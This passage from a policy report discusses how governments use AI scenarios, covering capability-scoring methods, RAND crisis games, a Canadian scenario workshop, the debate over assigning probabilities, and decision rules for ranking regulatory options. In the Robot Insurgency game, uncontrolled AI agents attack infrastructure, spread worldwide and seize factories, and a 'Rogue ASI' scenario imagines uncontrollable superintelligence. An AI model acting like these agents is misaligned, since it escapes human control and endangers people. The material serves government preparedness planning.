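| AI and cyberattacks | Intent; concentration of access; human approval |

Choosing the factors first makes gaps and biases easier to see. Of the 15 national planning scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency once used, 12 concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities focused heavily on that threat. The AI library would need 32 scenarios to cover every combination. It has 28 or 29 (the paper gives both counts), so a few combinations have no scenario.

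A capability in this system is a pair made up of a function and a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, together mean cutting off a model that people are already using. The team listed 65 such pairs. Raters then answer five questions about each capability in each scenario:

- **Applicable (A):** Does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable (D):** Could a competent government improvise it in time?
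- **Necessary (N):** Would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?
- **Effectiveness (E):** How much would it help, from 1 (negligible) to 3 (major)?
- **Externalities (X):** How much harm would it cause, from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe)?

Mengesha and colleagues describe a no-regret capability as one that is useful whatever future arrives and never backfires. Their formal test counts the scenarios s in which a capability c is applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful:

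no-regret(c) = |{ s : A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 }|

A capability's score is the number of scenarios in which it passes divided by the total number of scenarios, so scores can be compared across capabilities. In an invented example with 28 scenarios, cutting off a model is applicable in 20 and at least partly effective in 15 of those, but causes severe harm in three of the 15. It passes in 12 scenarios, so its score is 12/28, or 0.43.

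The formula is less strict than the description. It leaves out the three scenarios in which the measure does severe harm but does not subtract them, so a capability could rank high and still do severe harm in some scenarios. It also ignores expense, since a measure that costs only money gets the best possible score for externalities. An official should read the result as "helps in many of these scenarios" and check the harmful cases separately.

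In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising the responsible institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every decision rule. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive measures, those with an effectiveness of 3, under which mobilisation's share fell to 0.04 and containing deployed models led with 0.32. In the team's judgment, then, coordination is needed in almost every crisis but is seldom decisive.

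The raters also thought governments could improvise less in some crises than in others. The gap between the capabilities a scenario required and those a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, against 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, and none of the 12 had a substitute, so a government that had most of them might still fail.

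These figures mainly illustrate the method, because there were so few ratings and all of them came from the team itself. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the ranking as tentative. A full exercise would need 1,820 sets of judgments (65 × 28) from each complete round of raters. The choice of scenarios also affects the scores, because each extra cyberattack in the library raises the score of every capability that helps against cyberattacks. The team compared its library with the five British worlds and found that every crisis could happen in at least two of them, sometimes in a weaker form. But the crises fitted Take-Off much better than Slow Burn, where most of them could not happen. A finance ministry that considered Slow Burn likely would have reason to give the results less weight.

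The practical advice is modest enough to hold despite these doubts. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to name a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, and to review their working relationships with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. Both steps require few resources, and they matter to the imaginary licence because a regulator that receives an incident report must be able to act on it. California's SB-53, in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, require developers to report serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues note that such laws don't specify what the state must then be able to do.

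### Crisis games

In a crisis game, players take official roles and respond to a scenario as it unfolds. RAND reports in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of games about advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. The games run on a platform called Infinite Potential, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the format.

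A game lasts two hours and usually has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In a typical American game, they play the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players and they discuss what to recommend. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players reconsider their first decisions. In some games they also backcast, asking what earlier action could have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record the questions the players' decisions depended on, and the capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

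In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, if China was behind the attack, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI system was acting on its own, and the US could hardly do both. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

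The players also looked for responses that would make sense whoever was to blame. They settled on strengthening defences for infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and making plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. This was a small stress test that checked responses against possible attackers instead of scenarios.

RAND has since published results from much larger groups of games. It ran 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026 about AI that advances faster than governance, with social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control all at risk. Two of the five scenarios concerned energy, one in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula, and the other three were Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. A group of 17 games from October 2025 to February 2026 took place in Europe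 or used European scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 economic games from April 2025 to May 2026. The groups overlap (Business and Civil Society appears in both groups of 26), so adding these figures together could count some games twice.

Players in the economic games worried that AI would displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment systems could respond. Income tax receipts would then fall as demand for public spending rose. They wanted emergency spending powers that governments would authorise in advance and activate once job losses passed a set level. They found no good answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster could destabilise the US at home, while adopting it more slowly could weaken its economic and geopolitical position.

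*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three further games, which RAND Europe ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. Criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model that the government had publicly funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which removed whatever leverage the ministers had over FlowGPT's developer. A licence would face the same problem in Open Frontier.

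Several needs recur across the series. Players often couldn't tell quickly enough who or what had caused the crisis. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, a Chinese influence campaign exploits anger about AI and job losses before attackers damage AI facilities, and players struggled to separate protest from foreign interference in time to act. Governments also relied on AI developers for information about the developers' own systems, and the European officials and players in the economic games wanted to be able to evaluate models independently. Players also wanted plans and clear thresholds before the crisis began. Shamir and colleagues report that officials without agreed thresholds spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Other needs depended on the subject. For example, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights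 from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, list better biological surveillance and early warning among the proposed capabilities.

Rich Girven, who helps run the series, describes this as structured feedback for a policy field that is still largely speculative. A game can reveal that nobody in the room knows which agency has the authority to disconnect a data centre, which officials can quickly check, or that two plans would undermine each other. Because the feedback comes from people imagining a crisis, it can't establish how likely that crisis is or whether a capability the players wanted would work.

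The design of a game also influences what players ask for. Robot Insurgency withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so players unsurprisingly wanted better attribution. Notetakers look for missing capabilities and plans in every game, and they generally find some. Agreement between games is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies with different designs. Players also don't have to fit their requests into a budget, so the requests have no clear order of priority.

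The choice of players matters too. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency games, 33 were analysts and only seven were current or former senior officials. One game had no senior officials. The Societal Warfare players included law students and RAND's own researchers. Analysts, students and researchers may spot problems that officials miss, but their choices are a poor guide to what a cabinet would do under pressure. In the economic games, an AI tool combined the notes before researchers reviewed the findings, which could obscure minority views. Smith and colleagues want many more runs of each scenario before they judge which policies are best. Finding out whether officials prepare any better after playing would need different evidence.

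### Canada's day of scenarios

The Canadian exercise gave officials a whole day and several contrasting futures, instead of two hours in one crisis. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office held a workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. According to CIGI, the organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, then chose five of the 30 resulting combinations.

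| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely more capable than in 2026, but more reliable | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many computer tasks, but short of AGI | Gradual loss of human influence over decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate internationally to avoid conflict |
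| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that nobody controls | The end of humanity | Cooperate internationally to prevent its development |

Superintelligence (ASI) here means AI far beyond human ability at most or all cognitive tasks. It appears in three of the five scenarios because the organisers deliberately favoured extreme futures, which they thought governments had neglected. They included controllable superintelligence, even though they considered it highly unlikely on short timelines, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

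Their main advice was that governments should start preparing at once, including for AGI or superintelligence within five years. They also recommended international cooperation, arms control for military AI, and checks to stop any company, leader or country from using AI to seize power. The choice of scenarios partly explains the emphasis on cooperation, which is the leading response in all three superintelligence scenarios. A set with three slow futures would probably have produced more advice about training workers and spreading useful tools.

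CIGI's advice on AI adoption shows how officials can deal with a measure that suits only some scenarios. In AI Stall, the country gains from adopting AI widely. In Precarious Precipice, a country that adopts too little falls behind its rivals, while one that adopts too much makes its critical systems fragile and may gradually hand over important decisions to AI. CIGI therefore recommends promoting reliable AI in general, while identifying areas where governments may need limits, such as nuclear launch, critical infrastructure and personal companionship.

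CIGI also recommends something close to the imaginary British licence. Scientists from many countries would define dangerous levels of capability, and developers would need authorisation before building a system above those levels. The rule would not rely on computing power, and it would apply before development instead of before release, which is where the British licence failed in Take-Off. But regulators would have to predict what a system could do before it existed, and the rule would achieve little unless the US and China joined. CIGI concedes that avoiding the worst risks will probably require cooperation from every government with jurisdiction over a leading AI company, and suggests that other countries lay the foundations if the leading powers refuse.

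Canada published a new AI strategy in June 2026, 15 months after the workshop. According to Policy Forum Politique (2026), a Canadian series of expert opinions on national security, the strategy discusses the economic benefits of AI at length and calls for some sovereign capabilities, but does not address security or military matters. Officials may be handling these elsewhere, perhaps in secret, so the omission does not prove that they ignored the exercise.

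## Why are the scenarios left without probabilities?

In the British and Canadian examples, officials test a policy in five futures without being told which one to expect. The scenario writers leave out probabilities on purpose, for different reasons. Hobbs and colleagues assign none because they think AI's future is too uncertain to forecast accurately. The Government Office for Science puts estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its work, and adds that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead there, rather than about which was more probable.

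Whether probabilities could be added later depends on why they were left out. If the evidence is too thin, better evidence could justify adding them. But better evidence wouldn't stop numbers from distracting readers, and might make the distraction worse by making the numbers more credible. The method itself allows probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe*, which looks three years ahead, includes probability assessments.

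### Can the scenarios share out 100%?

The probabilities of several outcomes add up to 100% only if no two outcomes can both happen (they are mutually exclusive) and one of them must happen (they are exhaustive). For any two outcomes A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

and the last term is zero only if A and B exclude each other. The faces of a die meet both conditions. Scenario sets usually fail at least one.

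The four futures from Policy Horizons Canada could all come true in the same country. AI could be everywhere, serve as a companion, make mistakes that nobody is accountable for, and change most jobs. A forecaster could give each future 80% without contradiction, because whether each one happens is a separate question. The total would be 320%, so readers could not treat the figures as 100% divided among four alternatives.

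The OECD's four rates of progress exclude each other, because AI progress can't both stall and accelerate over the same period. But Hobbs and colleagues say the scenarios don't cover every possible future. If AI advanced quickly until 2027 and then stopped, a forecaster who looked at the path might place that future near Progress Stalls, while one who looked only at the level reached by 2030 might place it under Progress Continues. The nine ability scores, each from 1 to 5, allow 5⁹ = 1,953,125 profiles, and the main scenarios describe four of them. Anyone assigning probabilities would first need a rule for sorting all the others.

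The British case is more confusing because the scenarios are mutually exclusive, but the Government Office for Science says they aren't. They can't all be true of the same place at the same time. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task in 2030, while in Slow Burn skilled people are still better at strategy and negotiation that year. The Office's reason is that the real future will include elements of each scenario and could pass from one into another, but this can happen even if the scenarios exclude each other. Slow Burn's fake election videos could appear alongside Transformation Economy's job losses, and a world that looked like Slow Burn in 2030 could look like Take-Off in 2038.

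A probability for Slow Burn would be meaningful but not very useful, because it would be tiny if 2030 had to match the narrative in every respect and close to 100% if one matching element were enough.

A forecaster could get around this by assigning every possible future to the scenario it most resembles. That makes the list exclusive and complete, but the weights then depend on how the forecaster measures resemblance. For example, a future might have the same scores as Take-Off except that security is 4 instead of 1. This is the fairly safe version of very capable AI that the British set lacks. If the forecaster adds up the differences across the six uncertainties, this future is 3 points from Take-Off and 5 from Transformation Economy, so it counts as Take-Off. If the forecaster squares each difference first, which gives more weight to one large gap than to several small ones, the distances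 become 9 and 7, and it counts as Transformation Economy. Both methods are reasonable, and a department could move much of the probability from one scenario to the other by switching between them.

Any set of scenarios also leaves out the futures nobody has thought of. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, faced this problem with its emissions scenarios in 2000. It used the term "completeness uncertainties" for everything that analysts leave out because they lack knowledge, and held that nobody can quantify these even in principle. A forecaster can always add a "something else" category to bring the total to 100%, but any number for that category is a guess about how much the group has failed to imagine.

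This is a good argument against dividing 100% among five narratives, but it doesn't rule out every use of probability. For example, whether AI can complete a month-long software task by 2030 is a yes-or-no question, so its two answers cover all the possibilities.

### The likeliest future becomes the plan

Scenario planners had a more practical objection, which *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces to the first corporate projects. In the early 1970s, Ian Wilson's team at General Electric wrote four futures for the American consumer market and gave them intuitive probabilities. Pierre Wack's team at Shell wrote two futures for the oil industry without probabilities. Wack believed that managers already relied too heavily on financial forecasts, and that a scenario with a probability attached would look like another forecast. Wilson later worked closely with the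 Shell planners and stopped using probabilities.

They worried that managers would prepare for the scenario marked 50% and neglect the one marked 10%, even if the latter posed the greatest threat. They also found that teams could usually agree on which scenarios were plausible but rarely on how probable each one was. If the people who write the scenarios must later carry out the plan together, arguing over percentages may do more harm than good. This probably applies even more to an intergovernmental body. Delegations from nine countries contributed to the OECD's paper, and a government might not welcome an official estimate of the chance that its workers will lose their jobs.

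Numbers can also seem more reliable than they are. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) use the philosopher Whitehead's phrase "fallacy of misplaced concreteness" for treating an abstract estimate as a fact about the world. A minister who hears "15%" may forget that the figure is an estimate made by eight people.

These are claims about how readers behave, and they rest mostly on planners' experience. Leaving out the numbers doesn't reliably solve the problem. After the Canadian workshop, CIGI advised governments to prepare for the full range of AI futures, including slow ones. A commentary from a Canadian security research network, RAS-NSA's *What security benefits or risks should the government of Canada consider*, reports this conclusion as a call to prepare for human-level or superhuman systems within five years,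 and leaves out the slower futures. CIGI made that omission easy by singling out the fastest futures as crucial, even though it hadn't given them a probability.

### Why a detailed story is improbable

A narrative becomes less probable with every detail the writer adds, because all the details have to come true together. The version of the Centre's Plateau scenario that ends with a wave of hacking depends on at least six: the data shortage, the investment slump, the giant training run, its success, the rival's open-weight model and the attacks that follow.

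Suppose a reader gives each of these a generous 70% and treats them as independent. The probability of all six is

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12.

Each part is more likely than not, but the whole story has only about a one in eight chance of being right. If the reader also gives its timing a 10% chance of being right, the overall probability falls to about 1%.

In a good scenario, however, writers choose developments that make each other more likely, so the reader should multiply the probabilities of each development given those before it. If the first development has a 70% chance and each of the five later ones has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the scenario's probability is 0.7 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. Even with this dependence, a scenario cannot be more probable than its least probable development.

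People often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters gave a higher probability to the break combined with a Soviet invasion of Poland than others gave to the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, so the combination felt more likely, although it could not be more likely than the break alone.

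If a team put honest probabilities on its narratives, the figures would therefore largely reflect how much detail each writer had included. A one-paragraph scenario would get a higher probability than a ten-page one about the same future. Officials might then dismiss the longer scenario as a 1% risk, when the danger it illustrates is much more likely than that. Large-scale misuse of an open-weight model, for example, could happen in many ways, and the probabilities of separate routes add up. Ten mutually exclusive stories with a 3% chance each would make the misuse 30% likely. Anyone planning around just one of those stories should still worry that it has only a 3% chance of happening.

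### The case for weights

Millett thinks planners gave up on probabilities too easily. They objected because they assumed that a probability is a projection of past data, and nobody has data from the future. But a Bayesian probability is a degree of belief based on whatever a person knows, including intuition and expert judgment, and revised as evidence arrives.

The revision follows a simple rule. To compare a fast future with a slow one, an official multiplies the current odds by how much more probable the new evidence is in the fast future:

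new odds = old odds × P(evidence | fast) / P(evidence | slow).

Suppose one official thinks the two futures are equally likely, with odds of 1 to 1, while another gives the fast future a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. A new AI system then passes a test, and both agree that this result was four times as probable in the fast future as in the other. The first official's odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. The second's become 4 to 9, or about 31%. They still disagree, but both had to raise their estimates, and an official who refused to would have to explain why the evidence didn't count.

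The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario began with the same standing as the other three, and it still has that standing in the published paper, although events have already overtaken it. A team that had assigned probabilities would have had to lower the one for Progress Stalls, but an unweighted set has no probability to revise.

Millett also argues that teams and executives who are given no probabilities drift towards the scenarios they find most interesting, although they are supposed to treat all of them equally. Those scenarios tend to reflect wishful thinking and the organisation's culture. In Millett's view, having to estimate probabilities makes people consider likely futures that they dislike and explain their judgments, so that colleagues can find the hidden assumptions. These arguments draw on more than 100 projects, most of which used software that assigned probabilities to as many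 as 24 factors. Millett helped develop that software and later ran a consulting company in the same field, and the paper doesn't compare teams that used probabilities with teams that didn't. Millett makes a fairly modest recommendation, though, which is to use probabilities when there is enough time and money and the people involved are comfortable with them.

Many planners who reject probabilities tell managers to consider all the scenarios equally likely. This still assigns probabilities, such as 20% to each of five scenarios, and the result depends on how the team happened to divide up the future. For example, AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually all cognitive work by 2030 appears in three of CIGI's five scenarios, one of the OECD's four and one of the five in the current British set. Equal weights would make it 60% likely under CIGI's set, 25% under the OECD's and 20% under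 the British one.

In the British revision, the office merged the two scenarios that had the most capable AI. A reader who weighted the scenarios equally would therefore have cut the probability of such AI from 40% to 20%, just as the office was coming to expect faster progress.

Planners can reply that they mean equal attention, not equal likelihood. That is reasonable in a workshop but less helpful when a department has to divide its budget, because giving a scenario a fifth of the money assigns it a weight, even if the department doesn't call it one.

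### The climate dispute

A quarter of a century ago, climate scientists argued publicly about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. The IPCC's 2000 report contained 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions over the 21st century, built with six computer models. It stated that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them and that the full range best described the uncertainty.

Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the scenarios, answered in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely.

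Some IPCC contributors then pushed for agreed probabilities in the next assessment. They argued mainly that if experts gave no odds, decision-makers would make up politically motivated ones. Lempert and colleagues, who included Nakicenovic, doubted that expert odds would prevent this, because decision-makers tend to believe the estimates that suit their values. They also noted that experts routinely underestimate uncertainty, so official probabilities could lead governments to concentrate resources on too narrow a range of futures.

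Lempert and colleagues accepted some uses of probability. Researchers could estimate how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases by comparing models with temperature records going back to 1856. Future emissions were harder to estimate because they depend on social and economic forces that change over time and affect one another. Similarly, AI forecasters can extrapolate the growth of computing power from years of data, but they have no comparable record for predicting whether rival governments will sign a treaty. The IPCC eventually included this distinction in its terminology, under which a projection of a single element, such as emissions, may be probabilistic, while scenarios "do not ascribe likelihoods" (IPCC, 2007).

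Assigning probabilities is also difficult because the odds depend on what governments do. *Global-Change Scenarios*, from the US Climate Change Science Program, distinguishes between people who adapt to climate change and people who decide whether to limit it. A port manager has almost no influence on global emissions. If very high emissions seem unlikely because governments will probably act before then, the manager can reasonably leave them out of the port's plans. A government deciding whether to act can't use the same estimate to conclude that strict limits are unnecessary, because the estimate assumes that governments will probably impose them.

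The same problem arises in AI policy. A hospital regulator may decide not to plan for Take-Off because it assumes major governments will prevent it. But the officials who would have to prevent it need to see what happens if they don't. They should therefore specify which policies are assumed in any probability they use. The British scenarios leave out UK government action, so their probabilities would need to leave it out too.

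Climate research also shows what can happen when readers supply their own probabilities. In about 2011 researchers adopted four new pathways, again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, was the only one with no policy to limit emissions, so scientists often used it to show what would happen without such policies. Many papers and news reports then called it "business as usual", as if it were the expected outcome. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that reaching it would take roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Other scientists defended it as a good match for total emissions up to that point.

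A clear statement that RCP8.5 was unlikely might have prevented some of the confusion, but it would not have prevented all of it, because researchers would still have needed a no-policy case and the set contained only one. The names of AI scenarios can lead to a similar mistake, since a busy official who wants a default future will probably pick the one called Progress Continues.

### Weights that return unannounced

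The makers of the AI scenario sets chose not to publish probabilities, but they had already judged likelihood when they removed implausible combinations, in effect giving those futures a probability of zero. The Centre, for example, dropped an arms race without automated AI research partly because AI would "likely" not become a high enough security priority. In the house-price and pandemic experiment, people gave much the same ranges for "plausible" outcomes as for "probable" ones, though planners may regard plausibility as a different kind of judgment.

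The Government Office for Science put likelihood out of scope, but its conclusions contain other judgments about it. The office writes in its key findings that AI will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030, and it expects a few companies to go on dominating the development of the most advanced AI. In Open Frontier, one of its five scenarios, many companies and countries compete at that level. The office therefore implies that a central feature of Open Frontier is unlikely, without mentioning the scenario. A department that reads only the narratives will give Open Frontier as much attention as the others, while one that reads the findings closely may set it aside.

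Hobbs and colleagues asked their experts what level of performance they expected in 2030. The answers matched the two middle scenarios, Progress Slows and Progress Continues, though every expert considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The OECD team reports this useful information in a late chapter. The executive summary says the experts agreed that no scenario could be ruled out, but it doesn't mention which ones they expected. In any case, nine interviews are too few to produce reliable probabilities.

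*The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations' later analysis of its scenarios, includes a judgment of likelihood under the heading "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". The scenarios alone can't support that claim, because the Centre chose them partly for their relevance to policy and left out at least one calmer future that it considered possible. The section also cites separate evidence, such as strikes by Hollywood writers and actors and employers' policies of using AI before hiring people. The Centre argues that existing systems will disrupt society even if progress stops, so the claim doesn't favour a fast scenario over a slow one. But it does count against any future in which AI changes little, and a ministry would be right to ask how unlikely the Centre thinks such a future is. The same analysis recommends that governments pair scenarios with specific,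 quantified projections.

CIGI is the most open about its views on likelihood. It calls a stall unlikely and urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios because of their "increasing plausibility", short timelines and scale. Since this treats plausibility as a matter of degree, the word effectively means "probability" here. CIGI also argues that even a 5% chance of human-level or superhuman AI within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan.

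That argument holds for cheap precautions, which a government can justify if the probability of disaster is 5%, and probably if it is 1%. But CIGI's proposal that nobody should develop such systems without authorisation would cost far more money than a contingency plan and forgo more benefits, so a government might support it if the probability were 50% and reject it at 5%. Officials will need some view of the odds to decide, and they can examine a published estimate more easily than one they have to infer from the word "plausibility".

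## Can unweighted scenarios rank policy options?

Unweighted scenarios can sometimes rank policy options. If one option does at least as well as another in every scenario, and better in at least one, officials can drop the weaker option without deciding which scenario is more likely. Decision theorists say the better option dominates the other. In the licensing example, the licence with two triggers dominated the one triggered by computing power alone.

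One option dominates another if it is never worse in any scenario, and its average then can't be lower, however the scenarios are weighted. But dominance seldom decides between serious proposals. Suppose a coin toss determined which of two options did better in each scenario. One option would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three scenarios, one time in 16 with five, and one time in 512 with the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings. Real policies differ in quality, and a good proposal may well beat a careless one in every scenario. Still, planners choose scenarios for their contrasts, so most proposals that reach a minister will have at least one scenario that suits them.

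An option is less likely to dominate another once costs are counted. Government staff who can test AI models were of some use in all five British scenarios, but doing without them is cheaper, and in Slow Burn a minister might prefer the savings. Dominance is even less likely when the options are different ways to divide a budget. If a ministry has £100 million to split between testing staff and backup suppliers for essential services, an extra pound might do more good on staff in one scenario and on suppliers in another. Moving money either way would then improve the outcome in one scenario and worsen it in the other, so no division would dominate any other.

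Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, found the same gap in the advice on crisis management, which tells organisations to prepare for a wide range of crises without asking what that costs. They think nobody can prepare for every possible scenario, and would instead have managers check whether each option is flexible, diversified and insurable against extreme losses. These are sensible criteria, but an option that meets all three may still cost more than one that doesn't, and the manager has to decide whether the difference is worth paying.

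### Three rules, three winners

Suppose a government is choosing between three policies for advanced AI. Under light rules, developers follow voluntary codes. Under licensing, they need official approval before releasing a powerful model. Under staged duties, their legal obligations grow as their models become more capable. Officials score each policy in three scenarios, with higher scores for better overall results. The scores here are invented.

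| Option | Slow | Continued | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Licensing | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Staged duties | 6 | 6 | 2 |

No option dominates another. Light rules let people benefit from fairly harmless AI in the first two scenarios, but leave the government unable to respond in a take-off. Licensing lets the government respond in a take-off, but limits those benefits in the first two scenarios. Staged duties come second in every scenario.

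The simplest way to choose is to average each option's scores, which gives every scenario equal weight. Philosophers call this the Laplace rule. Light rules rank first with an average of 5.33, ahead of staged duties at 4.67 and licensing at 4.

A more cautious official might look only at each option's lowest score and choose the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 0 for light rules, 3 for licensing and 2 for staged duties, so this official would choose licensing.

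A third rule uses regret, the gap between what an option yields in a scenario and what the best option there would have yielded. If u(a, s) is the score of option a in scenario s, then

regret(a, s) = (highest score in s) − u(a, s).

The highest scores in the three scenarios are 9, 7 and 5. Subtracting gives a new table.

| Option | Regret in slow | Regret in continued | Regret in take-off | Largest regret |
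|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Licensing | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Staged duties | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Officials then choose the option with the smallest figure in the last column, which is staged duties. The officials in this example agree on the facts and use one set of scores, yet each of the three policies wins under one of the rules.

According to TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010), the worst-case rule suits people responsible for health, security or safety, while least regret suits elected politicians who may have to justify a decision afterwards. Equal weights suit people who can list all the possibilities and are unlikely to be surprised, and almost no one in AI governance is in that position.

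Planners of power stations and other infrastructure often prefer the regret rule. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) attributes part of its appeal to its focus on scenarios where the decision makes a real difference. The worst-case rule can instead focus on scenarios where the decision matters little. Suppose officials add a fourth scenario, a world war, in which light rules score −9 and the other two options score −10. Light rules now have the best worst case because of a one-point difference in a scenario where AI policy hardly matters. Staged duties still have the least regret.

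Ranking options by their worst regret also has a weakness, because the result can depend on only two scenarios. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, studied choices along a scale, such as how much generating capacity to buy, where costs rise ever more steeply on either side of the best amount. In such cases, two extreme scenarios always determine the answer, and the others make no difference unless they become more extreme. The same happens in the AI table, where officials could delete the continued scenario without changing any figure in the last column. A team may therefore spend months on a careful middle scenario that never affects the decision, while the result depends on how it scored the two scenarios it considers far-fetched.

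Asking for a robust option raises the same problem, because someone has to decide what score is acceptable. If the lowest acceptable score is 3, only licensing passes in all three scenarios. If it is 2, staged duties pass too, and they have the higher average. If it is 4, nothing passes. *Robustness Metrics* compares ways of measuring robustness and reports that they can rank the same options differently.

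*How robust is a robust policy* applies five such measures to a European energy policy and favours those that keep average performance separate from its spread. For the AI policies, light rules average 5.33, with a gap of 9 points between their best and worst scores. Staged duties average 4.67 with a gap of 4, and licensing averages 4 with a gap of 2. Reporting both figures shows a trade-off that a single ranking would hide, but the minister still has to decide how much average performance to give up for a narrower spread.

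### A dial between hope and fear

The worst-case rule ignores everything good that an option might bring. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that combines each option's best and worst scores. If w is the weight on the best case, between 0 and 1, then

Hurwicz score = w × (best score) + (1 − w) × (worst score).

Light rules score 9w, licensing scores 5w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 2w, and staged duties score 6w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 4w. Light rules beat licensing when 9w > 3 + 2w, or w > 3/7 (about 0.43). Below that, licensing scores highest. Staged duties don't score highest at any weight, although they were the least-regret choice.

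An official can find their w by imagining an option that scores 10 in one scenario and 0 in another, then naming the lowest guaranteed score they would accept instead. An official who names 4 has a w of 0.4 and should choose licensing, while one who names 4.5 has a w of 0.45 and should choose light rules. Few people could say with confidence which score they would name, and it would be odd for a national AI policy to depend on the answer.

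The rule also ignores any score between an option's best and worst. If light rules scored 1 in the continued scenario instead of 7, their Hurwicz score wouldn't change, because their best and worst scores would still be 9 and 0. Their average would fall from 5.33 to 3.33, the lowest of the three options.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

Suppose the scenario team splits the take-off scenario into two, one in which a single company leads and one in which several do, and each policy scores the same in both. The policies' total scores change because take-off now counts twice, even though officials have learned nothing new about the policies.

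| Option | Slow | Continued | Take-off, one leader | Take-off, several leaders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Licensing | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Staged duties | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

Licensing now has the best average. Take-off's share of the weight rose from a third to half because of an editorial decision about how many scenarios to write. When the British office merged two of its scenarios, the change had the opposite effect under equal weighting, leaving less weight on the most capable AI.

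Splitting a scenario into two identical ones does not affect the worst-case and regret rules, because a second copy of a column adds no new minimum or maximum. The regret rule has a different weakness, which is that adding a policy option can change the regret of the existing ones. Suppose an adviser proposes emergency powers that would let ministers shut down data centres. These would be costly and useless in the first two scenarios but very effective in a take-off, so they score 0, 0 and 9. The best available score in take-off rises from 5 to 9, and every option's regret in that scenario has to be recalculated.

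| Option | Regret in slow | Regret in continued | Regret in take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Licensing | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Staged duties | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Emergency powers | 9 | 7 | 0 | 9 |

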